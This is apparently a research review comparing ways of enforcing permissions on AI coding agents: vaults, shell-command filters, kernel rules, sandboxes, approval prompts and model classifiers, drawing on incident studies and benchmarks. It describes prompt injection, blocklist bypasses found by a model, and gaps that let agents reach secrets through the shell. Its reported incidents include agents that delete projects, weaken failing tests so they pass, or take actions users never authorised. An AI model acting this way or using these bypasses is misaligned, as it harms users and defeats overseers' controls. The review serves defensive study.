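Kenney and colleagues conclude that keeping keys in a vault is "necessary rather than sufficient". They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. In their judgement, a vault reduces the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduces the score for a connection with too many rights only from 20 to 15. Prompt injection still scores 12 with a vault, down from 25, because it targets the agent's choice of action and an attacker may not need the key.

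Brokers can partly limit the damage from a hijacked agent. The one in *Caging the Agents* restricts how often an agent may send requests, where they may go and how large they may be. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker within those limits but can't steal the keys. Limits on size and frequency help against bulk theft, but they don't stop a single small request from deleting a database.

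Narrowing a credential's rights adds protection, but engineers disagree about how far to rely on it. OpenAI and Silverlock both want each credential to cover as little as the task allows. Anthropic objects that narrow scoping "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that such assumptions become less safe as models improve. It prefers to keep tokens where the agent's code can't reach them. That guards against theft, but the agent can still ask the proxy to use the token, so the token's scope matters just as much. Cowork uses both methods, keeping the user's credentials on the host and giving the session token reduced rights.

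Short lifetimes mainly protect against later use of a stolen credential. An agent can misuse a credential within minutes. Silverlock warns that an agent could read a database table and send the data out before monitoring designed for human speed can react. In the parser job, the database administrator could give the relay an account limited to a disposable copy of the test data. The agent could still ruin the copy, but the team could replace it.

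## Does the check see every action?

A rule can stop only the actions that reach its enforcement point. People who favour shared checks, layered filters, sandboxes, capabilities or brokers agree that the model can't be that point but disagree about where to put it. Every option misses some actions, and the most detailed evidence on which ones comes from a study of failures in existing products.

### What 290 reports show

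Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, which users file to report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, and Claude Code (97) and Codex (61) account for more than half. The team excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

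Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause harm. The team labelled 100 reports by hand to work out its categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the team reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Failures in the harness contributed to 218 reports, more than the model's mistakes (168) or the user's decisions (105). In 147 of the 218, an existing limit failed in at least one of three ways:

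| What failed | Reports |
|---|---|
| Rules on built-in tools did not cover the shell | 77 |
| A filter judged the text of a command, not its effect | 52 |
| A sandbox blocked legitimate work or left files inside it exposed | 41 |

The three figures add up to 170 because one report can show several failures. The causes overlap in the same way, so 218 out of 290 does not measure the harness's share of responsibility.

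The harmful operation was a write in 44% of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, a deletion in 39% and a leak of secrets in 17%. Leaks may be undercounted because they often leave no sign. In 8% of the reports where the user's awareness was known, the user never noticed the harm. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved stolen credentials.

Public reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code's 97 reports may only reflect a large number of users who post on GitHub. The study also covers only files, so it would not include an agent that deleted records from an online service without touching a file. Its authors were building YoloFS, a file system that acts on effects instead of command text, which is the remedy their categories favour. The reports are still good evidence that these failures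 happen in widely used products.

### Judging a command by its text

In the 77 reports, a harness restricted its built-in tools, but the shell could still read, change or delete the same files. A rule on shell commands doesn't fully close this gap, which is why Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary around a program. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* explain that the gap exists because rules at the tool layer govern tool calls, "not the processes they start".

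A shared check would close part of this gap. If requests to the built-in reading tool and shell commands both go through one procedure with one rule about `.env`, the agent can't get the file by switching between them, provided the procedure recognises the file in the command. The 52 reports about filters show why recognising it is hard. Many commands can read or delete a file, and the same command can have different effects depending on its arguments and the files around it. In the parser job, the command that starts the tests looks the same whether the test code checks the parser or prints the database password.

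Researchers easily find gaps in text filters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes ShellSieve, a tool that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. The tool had a language model propose ways around each list, then ran them in a sandbox to see if they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of workaround. *ParseGap* (2026) examined the command checks of eight coding agents and traced the faults to 17 root causes, seven of which were differences in how the check and the shell parse the same line.

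Yet the same kind of filter does well in tests where nobody is trying to defeat it. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six harnesses on 23 coding tasks with misleading instructions planted in the project files, tool descriptions and other material. Each task was run with and without a given security setting, and completed work and harmful effects were checked separately. Lists of forbidden commands lowered the rate at which harmful effects occurred by 40.4 percentage points, and lists of permitted commands lowered it by 48.1 points. Neither kind of list greatly reduced task completion, which rose by 5.2 points with forbidden lists, partly because blocking an attack sometimes kept a stolen key out of the agent's report, and fell by 1.5 points with permitted lists.

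These results are compatible because ShellSieve searched for a command that each list would miss, whereas the planted instructions in Zhu and colleagues' tasks suggested particular harmful actions. A text filter is therefore worth having against mistakes and unsophisticated attacks. But Zhu and colleagues also found cases where the agent could use a permitted tool or command to perform the forbidden operation another way, and a capable model that keeps trying to finish a task may find such a workaround without an attacker's help.

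### Tool calls and the kernel compared

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing where the check should be. The system enforces, in the Linux kernel, rules that an agent or a person has written. It labels processes, files and network connections, and passes labels between them when, for instance, a process reads one file and writes another.

The team chose 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects, such as running the tests before committing a change. For each rule, an agent produced five short records of realistic coding sessions. Two obeyed the rule. The other three broke it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script that the agent wrote and ran later, and one through a file that looked harmless but contained the forbidden action. The team replayed all 190 sessions under ActPlane and under three checks that work on tool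 calls: a model that judged each call, a set of text patterns, and FIDES, which labels values.

| | ActPlane | Three tool-call checks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected, of 114 | 77.2% | 34–40% |
| Direct violations | similar | similar |
| Violations hidden in another file | most of its advantage | almost none detected |
| Obedient sessions wrongly stopped, of 76 | 18 | 24–28 |

The overall gap depends on the test's design, which made two-thirds of the violations indirect. That proportion might be much smaller in ordinary use. The results for each type of violation are more informative because they correspond to what each check can inspect. Checking the tool call worked about as well as checking in the kernel when the call itself contained the forbidden action, but the tool-call checks had nothing to match when the action happened inside a program that the call started.

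In most of the cases ActPlane missed, it could observe the action. A model had translated each rule from English, and some of the translations were too narrow. After the model revised the rules once using evidence from the missed sessions, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is optimistic because the revised rules were tested on the same sessions, but it suggests that writing the rules was a bigger obstacle than observing the actions.

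Detecting an action also doesn't always prevent it. When Zheng and colleagues translated a larger set of 607 rules, 66% of the resulting clauses only warned the agent. Agents complied after 97.7% of detections when ActPlane explained what they had done wrong and after 31.4% when it refused without explanation, but an explanation would have no effect on an attacker's script.

A rule enforced in the kernel can still depend on a program's name rather than its effects. If an ActPlane rule names Git, for example, a different program that does the same job would get past it, as it would get past a text filter. A rule about file writes or connections would still hold, because the kernel can observe those whichever program makes them. Many instructions can't be written as either kind of rule. Of the 1,361 rules that the ActPlane team found in 64 projects, 45% were about events on which ActPlane can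 enforce rules. Another 38% required inspecting a file's contents, and 17% concerned reasoning, communication or style.

### One forgotten route

It is hard to establish that every action passes through a shared check, though supporters of such checks usually assume it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a design for checking agents' tool calls inside an operating system's kernel. An early version claimed to cover all 123 paths, but the current text withdraws that claim and lists six ungated paths among the system calls. The tested coverage still holds for the functions and MCP tools that the system offers to agents. *Metis* (2026) sensibly recommends that a gate report which paths it covers, because the same effect can pass through tools with different checks.

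*Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses the operating system to back up its check. The check works by wrapping each tool in extra code, so a tool that a developer forgets to wrap acts unchecked, and nobody notices. To prevent this, the kernel refuses all outside network connections except those that go through the gate. The forgotten tool then stops working instead of causing a leak. The kernel doesn't need to know what any request means, because it only has to block the other routes. *Kairos* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for files, the network and messages to the user, so that a tool call and a script the agent wrote reach its monitor as the same kind of event. The monitor does not cover the agent's installed tools or its credentials.

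Lower-level limits can also have the wrong boundary. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the sandbox in Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could use a working folder named by the model as its boundary. Commands could then write to that folder with the sandbox running, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. The flaw did not affect the block on network access.

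### Rules that get lost between components

A correct rule can be lost before it reaches a working enforcement point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes this difficulty to people expressing a policy at one level of a system and enforcing it at another, so some component has to translate the policy between levels.

Codex had a fault of this kind in March 2026. OpenAI was replacing an older policy format with one that treats files and network access separately and can block a folder inside a writable area. Parts of Codex still used the older format, which could not represent such a block. A Codex developer, bolinfest (2026), explained in *sandboxing* that when Codex granted a command additional permissions, it rebuilt the file rules using the older format, which could remove the blocks. Codex might then treat the command as allowed to write anywhere and therefore run it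 without a sandbox.

OpenAI merged the fix on 8 March, four days after bolinfest proposed it. In the same few days, it fixed the same loss in the code that sets up the macOS and Linux sandboxes and in the code that approves the agent's edits. The approval code could have approved a write to a blocked path without asking. Probably few people lost any protection, because users could not write such rules until OpenAI added permission profiles, which it was doing that week.

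The fault no longer applies, and OpenAI now documents that a narrow denial stays in force inside a broader permission. But the March fixes left some conversions between the formats in place. In late April, OpenAI (2026) was still removing steps that translated permissions into the older format and back, saying that they could lose file rules. Another change, OpenAI's *refactor*, put the logic for overlapping paths into one shared function, which determines which paths a command may read or write and which it may not open. This supports part of the case for uniformity, because Codex still enforces its rules in several places, and sharing one interpretation of the policy was safer than having each place work from its own copy.

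Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* stated that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on users' computers whatever configuration they chose, although OpenAI's documentation said otherwise. Duke did not give the version or settings behind this finding, so this case is harder to assess than the first.

A change that OpenAI made on 16 April is a likely explanation. Until then, according to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex applied rules that blocked reading by pattern, such as one for every `.env` file, only to its built-in tools. The change extended them to programs started from the shell on macOS and Linux. Before it, a user could have written such a rule, seen it block the built-in tool, and then found that a shell command still printed the file. Duke's testers may instead have had an older sandbox setting in one of their files, which makes Codex ignore the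 newer profiles.

Duke's warning is out of date about what users can configure. The April change included a test that runs shell commands under a rule against `.env` files and confirms that the contents don't reach the model. The warning still fairly describes Codex for people who write no such rule. Zhu and colleagues, whose data run to the end of August 2026, note that Codex's usual limit on writing leaves reading broadly open.

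### How far each approach reaches

For the `.env` file in the parser job, the main routes compare as follows.

| Route to the password | Check on tool calls | Operating-system rule on the file |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reading tool | covered | covered if the harness is also under the rule |
| Shell command that names the file | covered if the check reads the command correctly | covered |
| Script or test program that opens the file | only the command that starts it | covered |
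| MCP server on the same computer | the tool's name and arguments | covered if the server is also under the rule |
| Copy of the file on a code-hosting server | the request, if it is a tool call | not covered |

A shared check on tool calls, such as AEGIS or Progent, handles the first row well and treats tools consistently where separate rules might not. It would have prevented some of the 77 failures involving the shell, but not those in which a program did something that wasn't visible in its command. CaMeL's interpreter has the same limit. Tether avoids much of the problem because it records a command's requests to the operating system before accepting the results. Tether is also a shared check, so the weakness comes from checking at the tool-call layer, not from sharing a check.

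The reports give the strongest evidence against separate filters as products have shipped them. The shell gap exists because someone wrote rules for one route to a file and left another open. Layering can close the gap, but only if the layers cover the same file and are switched on. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 security features across 40 harnesses, and users had to switch on 109 of them.

A rule that the operating system attaches to a file has the best coverage on one computer, because it applies to any program that tries to open the file. In practice, coverage depends on which processes run under the rule, and the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex both leave out MCP servers. The 41 reports of badly fitting sandboxes also suggest that people remove a boundary that stops them working. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, network isolation cut harmful effects from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also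 cut completed work by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely because it blocked legitimate uses of the network.

Local rules don't apply inside a remote service. When an agent asks a project tracker to delete an issue, the laptop's kernel can detect at most an encrypted connection to an address. A tool-call check also has the tool's name and arguments, but it may lack reliable information about what the tool does. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex always asks for approval before an MCP call if the tool labels itself destructive. A tool with a missing or false label would not trigger that request. Only the service is certain to handle every such action, so the limit has to be in the permissions the service grants to the agent's credential.

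Object capabilities and brokers reduce the need for coverage, because a check doesn't have to catch what the agent's programs can't reach. This protects secrets well once a team has moved them out of the programs' reach, but it doesn't prevent the overwriting and deletion of files that make up most of Zhong and colleagues' cases.

### A test that could decide between them

No published experiment has compared how well a shared check, separate filters and the operating system enforce the same rules. ActPlane's test did not include separate filters combined with a sandbox, which is how Claude Code and Codex are meant to be used. HarnessSecurity-Bench changed one setting at a time, used one main model, and had different tasks for each kind of protection, so its figures can't be used to rank the kinds of protection.

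A decisive test would enforce one written policy in each of the three ways and in combination, with the same agent, tasks and attacks. Every forbidden effect would be reachable through each route in the table, and the researchers would report misses separately for each route, because an average would hide the differences between them. They would check for the effect itself, as Zhu and colleagues did, rather than for a suspicious command. They would also need attackers who know the design and can adapt to it, and they would count how many legitimate tasks were blocked and how often a person had to step in.

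If separate filters generated from the same policy missed no more actions than the shared check, the only remaining arguments for a single decision point would be that it can enforce rules about sequences of actions, such as a read followed by a send, and that it is easier to audit. If the shared check missed fewer even among single actions, its supporters would have evidence they now lack for their claim about coverage.

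## Can a rule tell a proper action from an improper one?

Even a check that covers every route can allow an action that isn't part of the task. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may permit payments to that vendor and payments of that size, so a check on the vendor or the amount would allow the renewal. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do.

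An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional payment software would also stop, because a renewal falls outside its rules. A company could hold its agent to the same rules, but would lose much of the benefit of an agent, which can read the correspondence around an invoice and proceed when details are missing. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments, but a person or system still has to recognise a new commitment when it looks like an ordinary payment.

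### Why fixed rules fit badly

Zhong and colleagues counted rigid policy as a cause in 130 of their 290 reports of file misuse. Some policies were too loose, and agents that could write anywhere in a project overwrote credential files, changed an editor's security settings and discarded uncommitted work. Others were so strict that users switched them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

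In the parser job, the agent has to edit code and may have to edit tests. A path rule that allows both also lets the agent weaken a failing test until it passes, which some agents in the reports did. A rule against editing tests would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from adding a test for the bug. Whether an edit is proper depends on what the developer asked for and what the edit changes, but a path rule only checks which file is being edited.

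Christodorescu and colleagues say that predicting permissions from a user's request is an open research problem, partly because requests often leave things out. Designers have tried to decide what to allow by asking the user, asking a second model, and having a model write new rules for each task.

### Asking the user

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with Anthropic's earlier figure of 93%. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

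Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with real projects. But the decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate.

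Even a careful user can't judge an action well if the approval prompt omits necessary information. User review contributed to 105 of Zhong and colleagues' reports. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. Codex showed a long line of shell code and offered to stop asking about the editing command it contained. Accepting that offer would have also approved later edits to other files.

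In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Among people who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

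Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and its sample doesn't represent all developers, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings or training would fix approval prompts.

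The respondents had clearer views on when an agent should stop and ask. For 65% of them, it should do so before it alters code that is critical, already in production or important for security, and 57% thought it should ask when the instructions could mean more than one thing. A harness that asked only at such points would interrupt people less. It is unclear whether people would judge the remaining prompts any better, and the 84% cut in prompts from Claude Code's sandbox doesn't show whether they would.

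Users could also write permission rules in advance. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven. People who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which meant they still had to decide when the action came up, and they then approved two-thirds of the improper actions they were shown.

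Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the participants who were asked to approve each action allowed it. Yan counted the call as improper because the task didn't request it, but some participants may have been glad of the help. Even so, the result is a problem for designs that rely on users to write the policy, because people can write rules that postpone nearly every decision.

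### Asking a second model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether the user authorised an action. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions reach the classifier. File reads and edits inside the project skip it, as do actions covered by the user's narrower allow rules. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let a command run arbitrary code. Other shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier. In the parser job, the classifier would therefore not examine either an edit that weakens a test or an attempt by a built-in tool to read `.env`.

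The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured what the second stage gains and loses:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | Artificial data leaks missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
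| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager if it is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. The full system caught about 83% of these actions, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be several points higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

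Auto mode did better in later tests. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring a tester's approval as well would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. Separately, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project.

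Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work.

Independent evidence is less favorable. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on jobs such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the user didn't mention this limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

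The next table gives the results for the same recorded actions before and after the team added a sentence stating what the agent could change.

| | Improper actions approved, before | After | Proper actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For 132 of the 143 improper actions, the deciding rule appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. A careful person with the same information might have approved many of them too. The high miss rates therefore partly reflect missing information, which a stronger model doesn't provide. Stronger models made no fewer mistakes in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, a stronger model appeared to help only because it refused to do the second stage's work, and Claude Code treats that refusal as a decision to block. The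 "after" figures are probably optimistic, because the team took the added sentences from the benchmark's own answers, while a developer's description of the limits could be incomplete or wrong.

The checkers also applied some of their rules inconsistently. Codex's checker rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the added sentences, it gave 30 improper actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them, usually because the effect was small or reversible. When Claude Code's checker assessed the same 24 improper actions three times with the original requests, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

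A classifier with more context is also easier to influence. Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier so that planted text can't sway it, and hides the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. But if a command cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whose job it is. Yang and colleagues' common test procedure stated the limits but withheld tool results, and checkers missed 60% of improper job cancellations. Adding the results reduced this to 4%. None of these tests planted instructions in what the checker read, so they measure the benefit of the extra context but not its main risk.

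### Writing new rules for each task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed using a model's judgement once, before the agent reads anything untrusted. Their system, Conseca, gives a model the user's request along with information the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. The model writes rules for that task with a reason for each, and the user can review them. Ordinary code then checks every action against the rules, so text the agent reads later can't change how actions are checked.

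In the paper's example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The model allows the agent to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email. These rules fit the request much better than a general permission to use email, but the subject-line rule is weak because the agent writes the subject line and could put "urgent" on any message.

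Tsai and Bagdasarian had an agent attempt 20 office tasks five times under each of four conditions. It completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 when it could do anything except delete, 12.0 with Conseca, and none when it couldn't change anything. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward security reports. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The results show that the idea can work, but one planted email is a weak test of security.

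The Conseca paper acknowledges two basic limits. The rules can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants, and a model that reads only trusted information can't foresee actions that depend on untrusted information. For example, if Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the model has to write the rules without reading the email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that Conseca assumes the model writing the rules is safe, and that a compromised agent could look for harmful actions that the rules permit.

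Later tests of similar systems found that generated rules often allow more than the task needs. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, took AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, generated thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't require, and recorded which ones each defence would allow. They weighted each call *c* by its potential harm *w(c)*, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action affecting money or other people. The privilege left open is

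*L* = (sum of *w(c)* over the unneeded calls allowed) / (sum of *w(c)* over all unneeded calls).

A defence that allows everything scores 1, and one that refuses everything scores 0. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the rules:

| | How it decides | Privilege left open | Fall in tasks completed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | a model judges each call | 0.08 | 11.3 |
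| CaMeL | labels and a fixed plan | 0.09 | 21.6 |
| Progent | generated rules, updated during the task | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| AC4A | generated rules, written once | 0.11 | 35.1 |
| Claude Code auto mode | a model judges each call | 0.30 | 3.4 |

The first four scores for open privilege are too close to rank, but the differences in completed work are large. Progent and AC4A both generate rules, yet only AC4A made the agent fail many more tasks. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its rules, open privilege rose from 0.10 to 0.16, while the share of necessary calls it allowed hardly changed. Rules can apparently become tighter without blocking more work if the system identifies which file or account the task concerns.

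Auto mode left almost as much open as a simple list of the tools each task needs, which scored 0.36. This is partly by design, since auto mode is meant to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, not every unnecessary action. But harmless calls don't explain the whole gap, because auto mode still scored 0.28 when the team gave the most harmful calls triple weight.

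In one banking task, the agent had to read a landlord's notice and raise a regular rent payment to 1,200. Progent's and AC4A's rules allowed the correct amount and three wrong ones, while CaMeL refused all four. Auto mode uses a model to judge each call, so it can consider details that a general rule leaves out. It allowed the correct amount and refused the only two wrong ones that the team could test on it.

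### What each approach needs from the others

A classifier needs some rules that its judgement can't override. Anthropic has added such rules for sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also relies on the user's messages to establish permission. When Sharma and colleagues put their test instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. File and network limits therefore have to cover cases like Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee.

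The classifier also needs the task's limits in writing, along with reliable facts about what an action affects. For example, a harness could look up a job's owner in the system that runs the job and give that to the classifier, without passing on any text that an attacker might have written. Labels showing where data came from would help the classifier decide which facts to trust.

Sandboxes and narrow credentials still require judgement about the actions they permit, but they can make that judgement easier. In the invoice example, the signing service could refuse contracts from the agent's account, so the agent would have to ask for the renewal even if every other check mistook it for an ordinary payment. Generated rules need a similar limit in case the model misreads the request, and a person to approve any new permissions the task turns out to require.

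Users need fewer and better permission requests. When an agent first tries to access a file, YoloFS asks the user and names the file, which helps, but the user still has to know whether the task requires it. An accounts clerk could judge a question such as "Renew this contract for a year?" more easily than a request to call a payment tool.

### Measuring how much judgement to automate

How well a classifier performs in practice depends on how often agents attempt something improper, which neither of Anthropic's accounts of auto mode reports. If the rate were one action in 1,000, ten of every 10,000 actions would be improper, and by Anthropic's first figures about two of those ten would run. The classifier would also block about 40 proper actions, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. The harm each mistake does matters as much as the number of mistakes, because an agent whose action is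 blocked usually just has to try once more, whereas a company could lose its customer database if an improper action runs.

A fair comparison of developers, a classifier and generated rules would use one written policy and attackers who adapt, as would a test of enforcement points. All three would judge the same actions during the developers' own work. Researchers would report missed improper actions and wrongly blocked proper ones separately for each level of harm, and repeat every automated decision to measure consistency. They would also record which improper actions more than one method missed.

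The comparison should include people who see only a few prompts, each about a consequential action. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing people fewer prompts may not be enough. Researchers would also need to count how often an agent has to ask what the user meant, which Yang and colleagues did not measure. If one question at the start of a task prevented most improper actions, companies could automate many later decisions with less risk.
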